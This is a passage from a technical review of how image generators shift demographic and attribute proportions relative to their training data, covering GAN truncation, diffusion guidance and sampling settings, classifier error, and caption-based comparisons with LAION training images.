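| Black | 0.576 | 0.603 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Asian | 0.279 | 0.319 | 14.5% | 12.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 0.191 | 0.246 | 20.1% | 16.5% |
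| White | 0.042 | 0.057 | 35.6% | 33.3% |
| Age | 0.034 | 0.059 | 37.0% | 33.0% |
| Smiling | 0.002 | 0.040 | 46.8% | 36.0% |
| Gender | 0.000001 | 0.002 | 49.9% | 46.8% |

With 10,000 images, chance adds at most about one point of error, and only 0.3 points for the smallest group, so it does not explain these changes. The fall from 2.5% to 1.8% removes more than a quarter of the Black faces, but it would fit inside an interval of plus or minus 1.2 points. The two studies do not contradict each other for this group, because one had too few images to detect a loss of the size the other reported.

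Tan and colleagues add that the bias becomes much more severe when they consider several attributes together. Most of that increase is arithmetic. For two attributes,

joint divergence = divergence of A + divergence of B + mutual information of A and B

where the mutual information measures how strongly the two attributes go together. Subtracting the separate divergences from their joint figures leaves 0.074 for age and eyeglasses in FFHQ and 0.103 in the outputs, so the generator did tie eyeglasses more closely to age. For gender and eyeglasses, the mutual information barely changed (0.032 and 0.033), and for age and gender it was 0.059 and 0.060. The links between those attributes were about as strong in the outputs as in the data.

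Tan and colleagues' classifiers are a weaker point. They were trained on CelebA and another face collection, and the researchers assumed that the classifiers worked reasonably well on FFHQ and on generated faces. Based on the race classifier, 2.5% of FFHQ is Black, whereas human annotators put the figure at 4%. If a classifier made the same mistakes on both sets, the true shift would be larger than measured. If it missed more Black faces among the generated images than among the photographs, the shift could be smaller or absent. Hand-labeling a few hundred generated faces would have helped to distinguish these cases.

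### How much truncation can explain

Truncation changes the proportions far more than a GAN without it seems to. When Maluleke and colleagues set truncation to 0.5 on the FFHQ model, Black faces fell from 4% of the outputs to 0%, while the white share rose. About 2,800 of FFHQ's 70,000 photographs (4%) show Black people, but an auditor who counted the truncated outputs would conclude that none did.

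The boundary model of latent space, in which a boundary at distance b from the centre gives an output share of 1 − Φ(b), leads to a similar result. Multiplying every code by ψ moves the boundary outwards in relative terms, so

share after truncation = 1 − Φ(b/ψ)

A share of 4% corresponds to b = 1.75. At ψ = 0.75 the formula gives 1%, and at ψ = 0.5 it gives 0.02%, or two faces in 10,000. A 20% group would fall to 4.6% at ψ = 0.5. These figures are rough because StyleGAN truncates the vector w, which is not Gaussian.

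In this model, truncation shrinks whichever group is smaller, and the experimental results match. Maluleke and colleagues trained a race classifier with 84% accuracy and used it to label 10,000 images at each of 11 truncation settings. Stronger truncation produced more faces classified as white with the FFHQ model and more classified as Black with the model trained on 80% Black faces.

People still have a reason to truncate, because truncated images tend to look more realistic. When annotators compared pairs of images from the FFHQ model, they judged the truncated one (at 0.5) more realistic 58.7% of the time. But their judgments also varied with race. In comparisons of real photographs, they picked the white person's photograph as more realistic 55.2% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. The photographs of Black people may have been of lower quality, or the annotators, whose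 own backgrounds the researchers did not record, may have favoured white faces. Either way, anyone who picks the most convincing samples from a generator is likely to shift the racial proportions, even if the generator preserved them.

Truncation probably does not explain the imbalance that Tan and colleagues found. They drew latent codes from the generator's original distribution, which implies that they did not use truncation. Their figures also suggest this, because the boundary model would need a different ψ for each attribute: 0.93 for the fall in Black faces, 0.86 for eyeglasses, 0.75 for age and about 0.22 for smiling. No amount of truncation would turn an even gender split into an uneven one, because a boundary through the centre would still divide the faces evenly.

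### Dataset size and poorly fitted models

Diffusion models have no such truncation setting, but Perera and Patel (2023), in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, found larger shifts in them. They trained a reduced version of ADM, a standard diffusion architecture, on all of FFHQ and on the 28,760 FairFace photographs labelled Black or white. They then generated as many images as each training set contained and labelled them with classifiers trained on the same collections.

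| Training data | Group | Training share | Share of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | Women | 55.3% | 58% |
| FairFace, Black and white | White | 57.5% | 66% |
| FairFace, Black and white | Men | 51.4% | 54% |

In each case the larger group's share grew. The samples were large enough to keep sampling error below one percentage point. Perera and Patel report that the share of people over 50 fell in the FFHQ model, but their results section lists identical age percentages for training and generated images, so that finding is uncertain.

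On FairFace photographs, the classifiers were 97% accurate for race and 99.15% accurate for gender. The paper reports 99.9% for gender in FFHQ, which a test on 300 images cannot produce, but the accuracy was evidently high. For a true white share of 57.5% to be measured as 66%, the race classifier would have had to label at least a fifth of the Black faces as white. That is unlikely for clear images but more plausible if the generated faces were poor.

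To study the effect of dataset size, Perera and Patel trained diffusion models and StyleGAN2-ADA models on balanced subsets of 300, 700, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 photographs. On the largest race-balanced subset, the diffusion model had an FID of 97 for white faces and 89 for Black faces, compared with 18 and 17 for the GAN. Lower FID is better, and well-trained diffusion models usually match or beat GANs. The diffusion models evidently did not fit their data well, so the shifts in their output may reflect unsuccessful training more than the diffusion method. The paper's main text also omits the sampler and the number of denoising steps, both of which can affect each group's share of the output.

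The diffusion models produced some groups too often even when trained on balanced subsets, which had no majority to amplify. On race-balanced data they produced too many white faces, and the excess was extreme with 5,000 and 10,000 photographs. The gender results had no consistent direction. Models trained on FFHQ subsets produced too many women at 300 and 10,000 photographs, too many men at 1,000, and roughly equal numbers at 700 and 5,000. Models trained on FairFace subsets produced more women than men, and the gap widened as the subsets grew, but the model trained on all 28,760 photographs produced more men.

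The GANs' output matched their training data more closely. Racial proportions were nearly balanced at every subset size, while gender proportions were nearly balanced with the larger subsets but skewed at 300 and 700 photographs. People aged 11 to 20 and over 60 were underrepresented at every size.

Memorisation may explain part of the pattern in the small datasets. Perera and Patel found that some generated faces were copies of training photographs, and that copies were more common when the training set was small. A model that copies some photographs more often than others will have skewed outputs even if the training set is balanced. For example, if a model trained on 150 women and 150 men reproduces 10 of the women five times as often as everyone else, the share of women in its output rises from 50% to 56%. But the strongest racial skew appeared in the larger subsets, where copying was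 rarer, so something else must have caused it.

The changes in direction between 700, 1,000 and 5,000 photographs could also be due to differences between training runs rather than dataset size. Perera and Patel averaged five batches of images for each subset size, which reduces sampling error but does not measure how much a second model trained on the same data would differ.

### Attributes without a clear boundary

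Zhang and colleagues removed several of these uncertainties. They trained diffusion models without guidance on CelebA and on DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs, and generated 10,000 images at each saved stage of training. They applied the same classifier to the generated images and to real photographs it had not trained on. On CelebA, they repeated the training with three random seeds, and each attribute's share generally settled at about the same value, so the remaining shifts are not just accidents of one run.

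They divided the attributes into graded ones, such as "smiling", "young" and "big nose", and clear-cut ones, such as "eyeglasses", "wearing hat" and "male". For each kind, they averaged the absolute bias shifts. The lowest averages reached during training were:

| Dataset | Clear-cut attributes | Graded attributes |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.71 points | 3.25 points |
| DeepFashion | 0.98 points | 4.73 points |

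The difference comes largely from the way a classifier turns an image into a yes or a no. It gives the image a score and labels it "yes" if the score is above a boundary, here zero. Suppose the scores for "smiling" follow a bell curve centered at zero with a standard deviation of 2, so that 5,000 of 10,000 real photographs count as smiling. Now suppose the generator makes every face look very slightly happier, which raises each score by 0.2. This slight change moves about 400 faces from just below zero to above it, so the count rises to about 5,400, a shift of four percentage points.

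The result is different for eyeglasses, because a face either has them or does not. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 faces have scores around +6 and the other 9,500 have scores around −6, again with standard deviations of 2. Hardly any scores are near zero, so the same rise of 0.2 increases the number of positive labels only from 512 to 517, or 0.05 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues proved the general rule. If f is the density of the scores, t is the boundary and all the scores move up by δ, then

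bias shift = ∫ f(x) dx, from t − δ to t

For a small drift, this is roughly f(t) × δ, the density at the boundary times the size of the drift. In the example, the density at the peak of the smiling curve is 0.2 and the drift is 0.2, which gives 0.04. The researchers counted attributes with a boundary density above 0.01 as graded. Human labellers also disagree about most of these attributes. A second classifier with a different architecture gave similar shifts, although it moved three CelebA attributes (bangs, blond hair and five-o'clock shadow) into the graded group.

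For a clear-cut attribute such as eyeglasses or hats, a large shift requires the generator to make more or fewer images with that attribute. Small shifts in these attributes are therefore better evidence that a generator preserves proportions than small shifts in smiling would be. By the same reasoning, the largest change Tan and colleagues found, in smiling, may come from a slight drift in facial expression.

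This account appears to conflict with the formula for labelling errors, which implies that a poor classifier makes shifts look smaller. On CelebA, the classifier's published accuracy and precision for "oval face" imply that it detects 46% of the oval faces and wrongly labels 19% of the others. If the true share of oval faces changed by 10 points, the measured share would change by only 2.7 points. The same change in the true share of eyeglasses would change the measured share by 9.7 points.

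The two calculations assume different kinds of change. The correction formula assumes that the generator changes the number of oval faces but not what the faces within each group look like. The decision-boundary argument assumes that every face becomes slightly more or less oval. Counting yes/no labels cannot distinguish between these cases, so a measured shift of 3 points in a graded attribute could overstate a drift across all faces or understate a change in the mix of faces. Comparing the whole distribution of scores would help to distinguish them, which is one reason to report more than the share of faces with each label. Zhang and colleagues found that the distributions for real and generated images were generally close.

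The clear-cut averages look better than they otherwise might because they are the best values reached during training and the researchers chose the sampler that gave smaller shifts. Many of the clear-cut attributes are also rare, and a rare attribute's share cannot fall by many percentage points. For instance, the classifier's accuracy figures imply that bald people make up about 2% of the CelebA validation photographs, so a shift of 0.71 points would be about a third of that group.

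On DeepFashion, the classifiers for "leather" and "square neckline" missed every positive example in the validation set, yet were about 98% and 99% accurate because both attributes are rare. With such a classifier, the measured shift can be close to zero regardless of what the generator produces. These are two of only seven clear-cut attributes in that dataset, so the average of 0.98 points is less informative than the CelebA figure.

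The CelebA comparison has a different weakness. Its validation photographs show about 1,000 celebrities, none of whom are among the 8,000 in the training set. For an attribute that stays the same across all of a person's photographs, the margin of error depends mainly on the number of people and is about three percentage points for an even split. Some of the measured shift may therefore come from differences between the two groups of celebrities rather than from the generator.

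Zhang and colleagues also compared architectures and model sizes on CelebA. A BigGAN model had larger shifts than the large diffusion model for both kinds of attribute, even though the two scored similarly on a combined measure of quality, variety and novelty. A smaller diffusion model, with a quarter as many channels in its central layer, had only slightly worse image quality but much larger shifts. Its average shift grew late in training, while its quality score hardly changed. The version with the best-looking images may therefore not have the most accurate proportions.

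### Balanced data with clear-cut classes

*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, October 2026) tested diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, in which each of ten classes of animals and vehicles makes up 10% of the images, so no class has a majority that a model could amplify. Classes such as frogs and ships are also far easier to tell apart than vague categories such as young and old faces. A separate classifier, 98.4% accurate on real images, labelled the outputs.

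EDM, a strong diffusion model from Nvidia, produced each class about 10% too often or too rarely on average with its standard sampler. In a sample of 10,000 images, a class that should have appeared 1,000 times might appear 900 or 1,100 times. Chance alone would produce an average deviation of only 2.4%. Horses and cars were too common, and birds and deer were too rare. DDPM, an older diffusion model, was much more imbalanced, with frogs making up 19% of its images and dogs and ships about 6% each. The sampling procedure may explain part of this, because Khilar converted DDPM to EDM's format and used a coarse sampler that roughly doubled EDM's imbalance.

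Khilar then tested whether EDM had learned the classes incorrectly by weighting the real images so that each class was as common as in EDM's outputs, adding noise, and comparing them with EDM's half-finished images. The comparison used a classifier that works on noisy images. One measure was how lopsidedly each pair of classes separates as the noise disappears. On this measure, EDM's correlation with the reweighted data was 0.974, compared with 0.981 between two halves of the real data. Its correlation with the original, balanced data was only 0.11. EDM's main error with the classes was therefore how often it produced each one. DDPM had a further error, because its images settled into a class later in denoising than the real data implied.

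A model can learn what every class looks like and still produce the classes in the wrong proportions. The training objective barely penalises this error, and image quality may not reveal it either. When Khilar steered EDM towards equal class shares, the average imbalance fell from 12% to 7%, while the FID stayed at about 13.

The measurements also indicate when the wrong proportions appear during generation. At each of 12 noise levels, Khilar paused the generation of 320 images and restarted each one 12 times with fresh noise. An image's class counted as settled at a given level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts ended in the original class, both at that level and at all lower ones. Whether an image would show a vehicle or an animal was settled earlier than its exact class, at about twice the noise level. Particular classes became visibly too common or too rare as the images were dividing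 into vehicles and animals. The classifier is weak on very noisy images, so the imbalance may start even earlier.

It is less clear why some classes gain at the expense of others. Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026) offer a possible mechanism in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*. They analysed a simplified diffusion model mathematically, with Gaussian classes, and found that it learns classes with more internal variation first. Class size matters less, but a large difference in size can reverse the order. If training stops at the wrong moment, the model may already have memorised examples of one class but barely learned another. Experiments with neural networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, broadly agreed with the theory.

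The theory treats very small classes separately. For images with N pixels, most classes start to become distinguishable when the diffusion time, which measures how much noise remains, is about ½ log N. For a class whose share is N^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, this happens only at

t = ((1 − a)/2) × log N

A Fashion-MNIST image has 784 pixels. A class that makes up 1 in 28 images has a share of 784^(−½), so a is ½ and the class becomes distinguishable at half the usual diffusion time, which is much later in generation. This formula gives only the leading term for very large images and does not predict a class's share of the output, but it suggests why a group of 3% or 4% might behave differently from one of 20%.

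Khilar found weak evidence that variation plays a role. The classes that EDM overproduced tended to have more varied pixels, with a correlation of 0.5 across ten classes, but a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in seven.

Not every diffusion model has errors this large. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) coloured handwritten digits red or green, with the share of red rising from 20% to 80% across the ten digits. Their model, which takes the digit as a class label, came within about two percentage points of the training shares when guidance was off. Colouring simple digits is an easy test, but the result confirms that a diffusion model can learn unequal proportions without exaggerating them much.

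### Amplification or a fixed lean

These results mix two kinds of bias shift: amplification, in which whichever group is larger in the training data gains, and a fixed lean, in which the same group gains whatever its training share, perhaps because its images are easier for the model to learn. Either could cause white faces to rise from 57% to 66%. Only a lean can appear on balanced data, and one appears in both Khilar's class counts and Perera and Patel's results on race-balanced subsets. The excess of white faces in the full FairFace model may therefore come from the same lean, although Perera and Patel describe it as amplification.

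Training on mirrored datasets can distinguish amplification of the majority group from a lean towards white faces. If a model amplifies imbalances, the share of white faces should rise when they make up 80% of the training data and fall when they make up 20%. If it leans towards white faces, their share should rise in both cases. Maluleke and colleagues trained StyleGAN2-ADA on such a pair of datasets, and neither model's output differed from its training data by more than the margin of error. Both effects are therefore likely to be small for StyleGAN2-ADA when each group has at least 2,400 training photographs. None of these researchers ran the same test on a diffusion model of faces.

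Model fit explains some of the disagreement about architectures. Perera and Patel found GANs more faithful than diffusion models, but their diffusion models produced much worse images than their GANs. Zhang and colleagues' large diffusion model produced good images and was more faithful than BigGAN. Architecture alone is therefore a poor predictor of the likely shift. Fit does not explain all of the disagreement, because BigGAN and the small diffusion model had larger shifts than expected from their quality scores.

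The results for StyleGAN2 are harder to reconcile. Tan and colleagues found that StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ was more skewed than its data on all seven attributes they measured, but the corrected counts of Teo and colleagues show that it was less skewed than its data when trained on CelebA-HQ. Sampling error is too small to explain the difference, and truncation does not fit the pattern. Classifier error could explain it if it biased the labels in opposite directions in the two studies. A difference between the datasets could also explain it, since CelebA-HQ has 30,000 photographs of celebrities and FFHQ has 70,000 of the general public. Having the same annotators label both generators' outputs and both datasets by hand would settle whether the reversal is real.

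Group size matters to an auditor because the same error is more serious for a small group than for a large one. A well-fitted model usually reproduces a common, clear-cut attribute to within a few percentage points, which is accurate enough to distinguish a training share of 30% from one of 50%. For a group near 4%, an error of that size could hide the group's near absence from the training data or make it look twice as common as it was. Hu and Pang's model of census records produced the smallest racial groups much too rarely. None of the experiments on faces used enough hand-labelled images to show whether image generators underrepresent small groups to a similar degree.

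## How sampling settings change the attributes one model produces

Most experiments on diffusion models with known training data don't use guidance, but text-to-image systems normally do. Guidance strength, the number of denoising steps and the noise added between steps can all change how often an attribute appears, even though the trained network stays the same. The share of a diffusion model's images that have an attribute is therefore defined only once these settings are fixed.

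### The effect of guidance on a share

In the ideal case, applying the guidance formula of Ho and Salimans means sampling from the distribution

guided density ∝ p(image | label) × [p(image | label) / p(image)]^w

The ratio in brackets is high for images that are more typical of the label than of the model's images in general, and w = 0 turns guidance off. Suppose that the ratio has one value for all images of men and another for all images of women. The odds of getting a man are then

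guided odds = (odds with the label)^(1 + w) / (odds without a label)^w

If men appear in 70% of a model's unguided pictures of engineers and in half of its unlabelled pictures, the odds of a picture showing a man are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 and 1, respectively. At w = 2, the guided odds are 2.33³ = 12.7, so 93% of the guided pictures of engineers show men. An auditor who took that figure as the share of men among engineers in the training data would overestimate it by 23 points, even if the network had learned its data perfectly.

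The result also depends on the unlabelled pictures:

| Group's share with the label, no guidance | Group's share without a label | Share with the label at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 93% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 70% | 38% |
| 4% | 10% | 0.6% |

In the third row, guidance turns a majority into a minority. This can happen because guidance exaggerates the difference between the labelled and unlabelled pictures, which does not always favour the larger group.

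### Why real samplers depart from the calculation

*What does guidance do?* (2024) explains why guided sampling does not reach the ideal distribution. The ideal distribution comes from sharpening the distribution of clean images, but a real sampler combines its noise estimates with and without the label at every noise level, so it sharpens distributions of noisy images. The result is different because it depends on whether sharpening happens before or after noise is added.

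Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solved a simplified case exactly. The labelled images form several Gaussian groups at equal distances from a centre, and the unlabelled images form a single Gaussian at that centre. Guidance multiplies each group's distance from the centre by 1 + w, which exaggerates its features. It also concentrates the outputs around the image that the sampler would produce from a starting noise of zero. For two well-separated groups, one of which has an unguided share of p, their solution implies

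guided share = Φ(√(1 + w) × Φ⁻¹(p))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal probability Φ. This has the same form as the boundary model of GAN truncation, with ψ = 1/√(1 + w). A 70% share becomes 82% at w = 2, compared with 93% in the first calculation. Both calculations predict a large rise, but they disagree too much for an auditor to use either one to work backwards from a guided share.

*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) studies a similar mixture of groups and distinguishes three stages of sampling. Guidance first pulls the noisy image towards the average of the class. The groups then separate, and some half-finished images still end up in the smaller groups however strong the guidance is. Finally, the images within each group become more alike. This suggests that a small group loses most of its share early, while the image is still mostly noise.

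### Guidance in trained models

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) varied the sampling settings of trained models without changing the networks. They trained some models on Biased MNIST, in which each handwritten digit has its own background colour in a chosen proportion of the images, and others on BFFHQ, a set of FFHQ faces in which most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. They then generated images of a given digit or age group and counted how often the colour or gender matched the majority pattern for that label. They also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer".

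The matching share rose with guidance strength. With weak guidance and few steps, it was below the training share, so the model reduced the bias of its data. With strong guidance, it was above the training share. It is uncertain where BFFHQ models crossed from reducing bias to amplifying it, because the paper gives the dataset's matching share as 95% in the text and 99.5% in a figure caption. An output share of 97% would be amplification if the training share is 95%, but a reduction if it is 99.5%.

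In the ten-digit version of Biased MNIST, 90% of the training images of the digit 9 had a grey background, compared with about 10% of all images. The odds formula predicts that guidance would give nearly every 9 a grey background, but at w = 12 the grey backgrounds disappeared. Roos and colleagues point out that grey is the average of all the colours in the dataset and that guidance pushes images away from the average. The formula assumes that guidance changes only the number of grey images, but here it changed the colours themselves. The researchers therefore studied guidance on a version with two digits, one red and one green.

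In *Stay Fair!*, Kim and colleagues found direct evidence that guidance determines which group gains. They steered a single model of coloured digits with two classifiers that had learned opposite colour patterns, and the shares moved in opposite directions. When they used the ordinary guidance formula without a classifier, about two-thirds of the change occurred between the two lowest guidance settings they tried, so an audit that compares only moderate and strong guidance could miss most of the effect.

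They also generated pictures of 33 occupations at five guidance settings. For FLUX.2, a text-to-image model released in 2025, the gap between the highest and lowest shares of women averaged 15.9 percentage points across occupations. Part of this gap is due to chance, because each share came from at most 100 images. Even if the true share were 10% at every setting, five independent samples of 100 images would typically span about 7 points. A modified form of guidance reduced the average gap to 8.4 points, so chance does not explain all of the original gap.

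Stronger guidance tended to raise the share of women only in occupations where that share was already above about 63% at the lowest guidance setting on FLUX.2, or 61% on Stable Diffusion 3. The odds formula would give this pattern if the unlabelled pictures leaned female. To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues shifted the empty prompt, which the model uses for its unlabelled estimate, towards "male". The thresholds moved to 50% and 52%. A strong male skew in guided pictures of an occupation can therefore come partly from a female lean in the model's unlabelled estimate, even if the training images were less skewed.

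### Steps and added noise

Roos and colleagues used a sampler that can add noise to the half-finished image before each denoising step. One setting controls the amount of noise, and two others set the range of noise levels at which the sampler adds it.

With fresh noise, more steps produced more images that matched the majority pattern. When 90% of the Biased MNIST training images matched the pattern, the share of generated images that matched was below 90% with few steps and above 90% with many. Adding more noise also raised this share. Without fresh noise, the number of steps made almost no difference in these small models. A second sampler gave very similar results, as did a dataset with two background colours per digit.

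In another experiment, changing only the number of steps moved the matching share from 46% to 74%, although the digits looked about equally good throughout. It is unclear whether this range includes the training share, because the figure's caption gives that share as 99.5%, but the sample images illustrating the result come from a model trained at 70%.

The sampler started at a noise level of 80 and worked down to nearly zero. Fresh noise affected the background colour mainly between levels 40 and 5, and made little difference outside that range because the colour is still undecided at higher levels and already fixed at lower ones. Other attributes are probably decided at different noise levels. In Khilar's tests, which used the same noise scale, the broad category (vehicle or animal) was fixed in half of the images by a level of 2.4, and the exact class by 1.1. A plain background colour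 evidently settles much earlier than the kind of object. Neither study located the range in which gender or age is decided in faces.

For the lawyer prompt, the male share in Stable Diffusion rose with the number of steps, from 94.9% at 6 steps to 98.7% at 250. The share of women therefore fell by three-quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. The researchers kept 5,990 images at 6 steps and 673 at 250, which gives margins of error of about 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points, so the change is too large to be due to chance.

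Labelling errors matter more when the share of women is this low. A vision-language model classified each person as male or not, and if it mislabelled 1% of the men, most of the 1.3% labelled as women would be men. Poor image quality at 6 steps might also have caused more errors. But a measure of image quality levelled off early while the male share kept rising, so poor images probably do not explain the whole trend. Roos and colleagues do not report the guidance strength for these images. They also did not estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training data, so their result shows that the male share of the output depends on the number of steps, but not that the model amplifies an imbalance in its training data.

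More steps do not always increase an imbalance. Khilar sampled EDM, the unguided CIFAR-10 model, in several ways. The last column below shows the deviation after approximately removing what chance would produce at each sample size.

| Sampler | Images | Average deviation from equal shares | After allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With fresh noise, 256 steps | 2,000 | 17% | 16% |
| With fresh noise, 512 steps | 1,500 | 13% | 12% |
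| With fresh noise, 1,024 steps | 1,000 | 14% | 11% |
| No fresh noise, 18 steps | 10,000 | 10% | 9% |

Here, going from 256 to 512 steps reduced the imbalance, and further steps made little difference. The type of sampler also mattered, since 18 steps without fresh noise gave a more even result than 1,024 steps with it. The same classes were too common or too rare under every sampler, which suggests that the network itself causes part of the imbalance.

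Developers also retrain models to work in only a few steps, and the faster version can produce different attributes from the original. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 fast models with the slower ones they replace, using prompts that left an object's colour open. After a correction for chance, the difference between the fast and slow models' colour distributions ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Two fast versions of SDXL produced fewer grey objects than the original, while a fast version of FLUX.1 produced more.

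These comparisons do not isolate the effect of steps, because the weights also changed, and often the guidance setting did too. DMD2, a fast version of SDXL, runs with guidance set to zero, but its colours had shifted in nearly the same direction as when Yin and colleagues raised the original model's guidance. The shift corresponded to a guidance setting of about 15 instead of the usual 5. Retraining can apparently build the effect of guidance into the weights, so the proportions may still reflect guidance even when it is set to zero.

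### Whether many steps reveal what a model learned

Roos and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. The first is that a sampler with few steps makes numerical errors early on, which push images away from the learned distribution. Later steps correct the images, but by then some have moved towards rare combinations. The second is that when fresh noise moves an image off its path, the new path will probably lead to the majority pattern, because most paths from noise to image do. Adding more noisy steps gives an image more chances to switch paths.

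These explanations are hypotheses, and the second is incomplete. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 half-finished images would end up with the majority pattern, and that fresh noise randomly resets the outcome for 100 of them. About 90 of those 100 would have followed the majority pattern and 10 the minority. If the new outcomes also split 90 to 10, about nine images switch in each direction and the majority share stays at 90%. For fresh noise to amplify the bias, the new outcomes must follow the majority pattern more often than the old ones did, perhaps because the network makes small errors that build up. The explanation also does not account for why the male share of the lawyers rose with the number of steps even without fresh noise. Restarting half-finished images many times, as Khilar did, would show how many switch in each direction.

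The researchers had also expected that any departure from the noise-free path would produce more rare images. Fresh noise did the opposite.

Because sampling settings can make the same model reduce or amplify a bias, Roos and colleagues ask which settings show the distribution it has learned. They propose solving the noise-free denoising equation exactly, which a very large number of steps approximates. This is a reasonable definition for an unguided model. In their small models, however, the matching share under noise-free sampling hardly depended on the number of steps. Many steps with fresh noise gave a higher share, so the number of steps alone does not identify the learned distribution.

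The proposal does not work with guidance on, because guidance changes the equation, and more steps then bring the sampler closer to the guided distribution. In the engineer example, the male share would settle above 80%, not at the 70% the model had learned. An auditor who wants evidence about training data should therefore turn guidance off where possible. Many text-to-image models produce poor pictures without guidance, and Kim and colleagues left out the lowest guidance settings for two of their three models for this reason. By measuring the share at several low settings, an auditor could at least see which way it moves as guidance weakens.

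### What an audit has to report

An audit's result applies to the sampler that produced the images. Raghavan, Singh and Madabhushi (2026), in *Fairness Evaluation for Diffusion and Flow Models Should Account for the Generation Path*, give a mathematical example in which two groups get identical results at one particular number of sampling steps and different results at any other. They do not claim that such cases are common, but the example shows that a fair result may not hold with a different sampler.

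To be repeatable, a report needs to name the sampler, the step spacing and the amount of any added noise, as well as the model version, prompt, guidance strength and number of steps. It also needs to state which guidance value turns guidance off, because this is 0 in Roos and colleagues' work and 1 in Kim and colleagues' text-to-image experiments. It should include any text the model uses for its unlabelled estimate, because changing that text can change the shares.

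*Beyond the Prompt* (2025), an audit of how six text-to-image models depict hospital professions, publishes most of these details. Its guidance settings range from 1.0 to 8.0, so a difference between two of the models might come partly from their settings.

The random seed determines an image's starting noise, and results from a single seed can be unreliable. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotyped defaults, scores from two single seeds had a correlation of only 0.62, and the benchmark's guidelines recommend using at least three seeds. Publishing the seeds helps others regenerate the images, but *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that the batch size, numerical precision and graphics processor can also change the picture. These details probably matter less for the share of images with a given attribute than for an individual image. In Khilar's tests, for example, precision made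 no clear difference to the class proportions.

An audit should also report its rule for excluding images and the number excluded at each setting. Roos and colleagues kept a picture of a lawyer only if a program found exactly one clear face at least 10 pixels from every edge. Kim and colleagues discarded images in which a program found no person or the gender classifier was less than 70% confident. If a setting makes one group's faces harder to detect or classify, such rules can change that group's measured share even when its share of the generated images stays the same. Users of closed services often cannot see or control the sampling settings, and the service may rewrite their prompts. They can still report the date, the prompt they entered and how often the service refused it.

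## Comparing text-to-image outputs with their captioned training images

Even an audit that reports every sampling setting needs to compare the share of a group in the model's outputs with its share in the training images. Outsiders can seldom measure the training share for a text-to-image model, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 were trained on the English-captioned part of LAION-5B, a dataset that was public. That part has about 2.3 billion image–text pairs. Researchers could therefore compare the share of women in the models' pictures of engineers with the share in the training images of engineers.

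Deciding which training images correspond to a prompt such as "a photo of an engineer" is difficult. A researcher could take every image whose caption contains the word "engineer", every image that appears to show an engineer, or only the images whose captions resemble the prompt. Each choice gives a different training share, so the same outputs can appear to amplify the training data's bias or to copy it faithfully. Roos and colleagues did not estimate a training share for lawyers because captions differ from prompts.

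### Selecting training images by caption

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, searched LAION for captions that mentioned any of 62 occupations and drew 500 matching images at random for each. They then generated 500 images per occupation with each of four prompts, which described a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling, and a photo of the person at work.

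The researchers filtered and labelled the training images and the generated images in the same way. They used a face detector to keep only images with exactly one face, and CLIP to label the person's perceived gender. They dropped any image for which CLIP was less than 90% confident. Seven people also labelled a sample of 200 images, and CLIP's labels matched the majority label on 98%.

For each occupation, they calculated

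amplification = |percentage of women in outputs − 50| − |percentage of women in training images − 50|

A positive value means the outputs are further from equal shares than the training images are. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

Seshadri and colleagues open their paper with the example of engineers, where women appear in 25% of the training images but only 10% of the generated ones. They chose it to show that captions can create the gap. Women appeared in 40% of the training images of engineers when the caption indicated the person's gender, but in only 10% when it did not, the same as in the outputs. Smith and colleagues instead use the 25% and 10% figures in their survey to illustrate amplification.

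### How captions can make a faithful model look biased

Suppose a dataset has 100 images of engineers. Twenty have captions that mention the person's gender, such as "female engineer inspects a turbine", and 17 of these show women. Of the other 80, whose captions do not mention gender, eight show women.

| Captions | Images | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention gender | 20 | 17 | 85% |
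| Do not mention gender | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 25 | 25% |

The prompt "a photo of an engineer" does not mention gender, so it resembles the 80 unmarked captions. A model that copies those images faithfully produces 10% women. An auditor who compares this share with the full set finds a drop of 15 percentage points, although the model has reproduced its data exactly.

This happens because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In LAION, Seshadri and colleagues found a gender indicator (a gendered noun, pronoun or first name) in the captions of 68% of the images of female mechanics but only 30% of those of male mechanics. On average, 59.5% of captions contained one. Indicators of female gender were less common in occupations where women were more common, with a correlation of −0.46.

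The size of the effect depends on how often each group's captions lack an indicator:

odds of a woman, unmarked captions = odds of a woman, all captions × (unmarked share for women / unmarked share for men)

Women appear in 17.6% of the training images of mechanics. The ratio in brackets is 0.32/0.70, or 0.46, so women appear in 8.9% of the mechanic images with unmarked captions. A faithful model would therefore show women as mechanics about half as often as the full set of captioned images does.

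### How much amplification remained

To make the comparison fairer, Seshadri and colleagues removed training images whose captions contained a gender indicator. Separately, they replaced the random sample with the 500 captions closest to each prompt, using a language model that converts sentences into vectors. This also changed the kind of person in the images. Random captions containing "president" included heads of companies and sports organisations, whereas the closest captions, like the generated images, mostly depicted heads of state. The last row of the table combines both changes.

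| Training images used | Average of four prompts | "Face" prompt | "Portrait" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random captions with the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| No gender indicator | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
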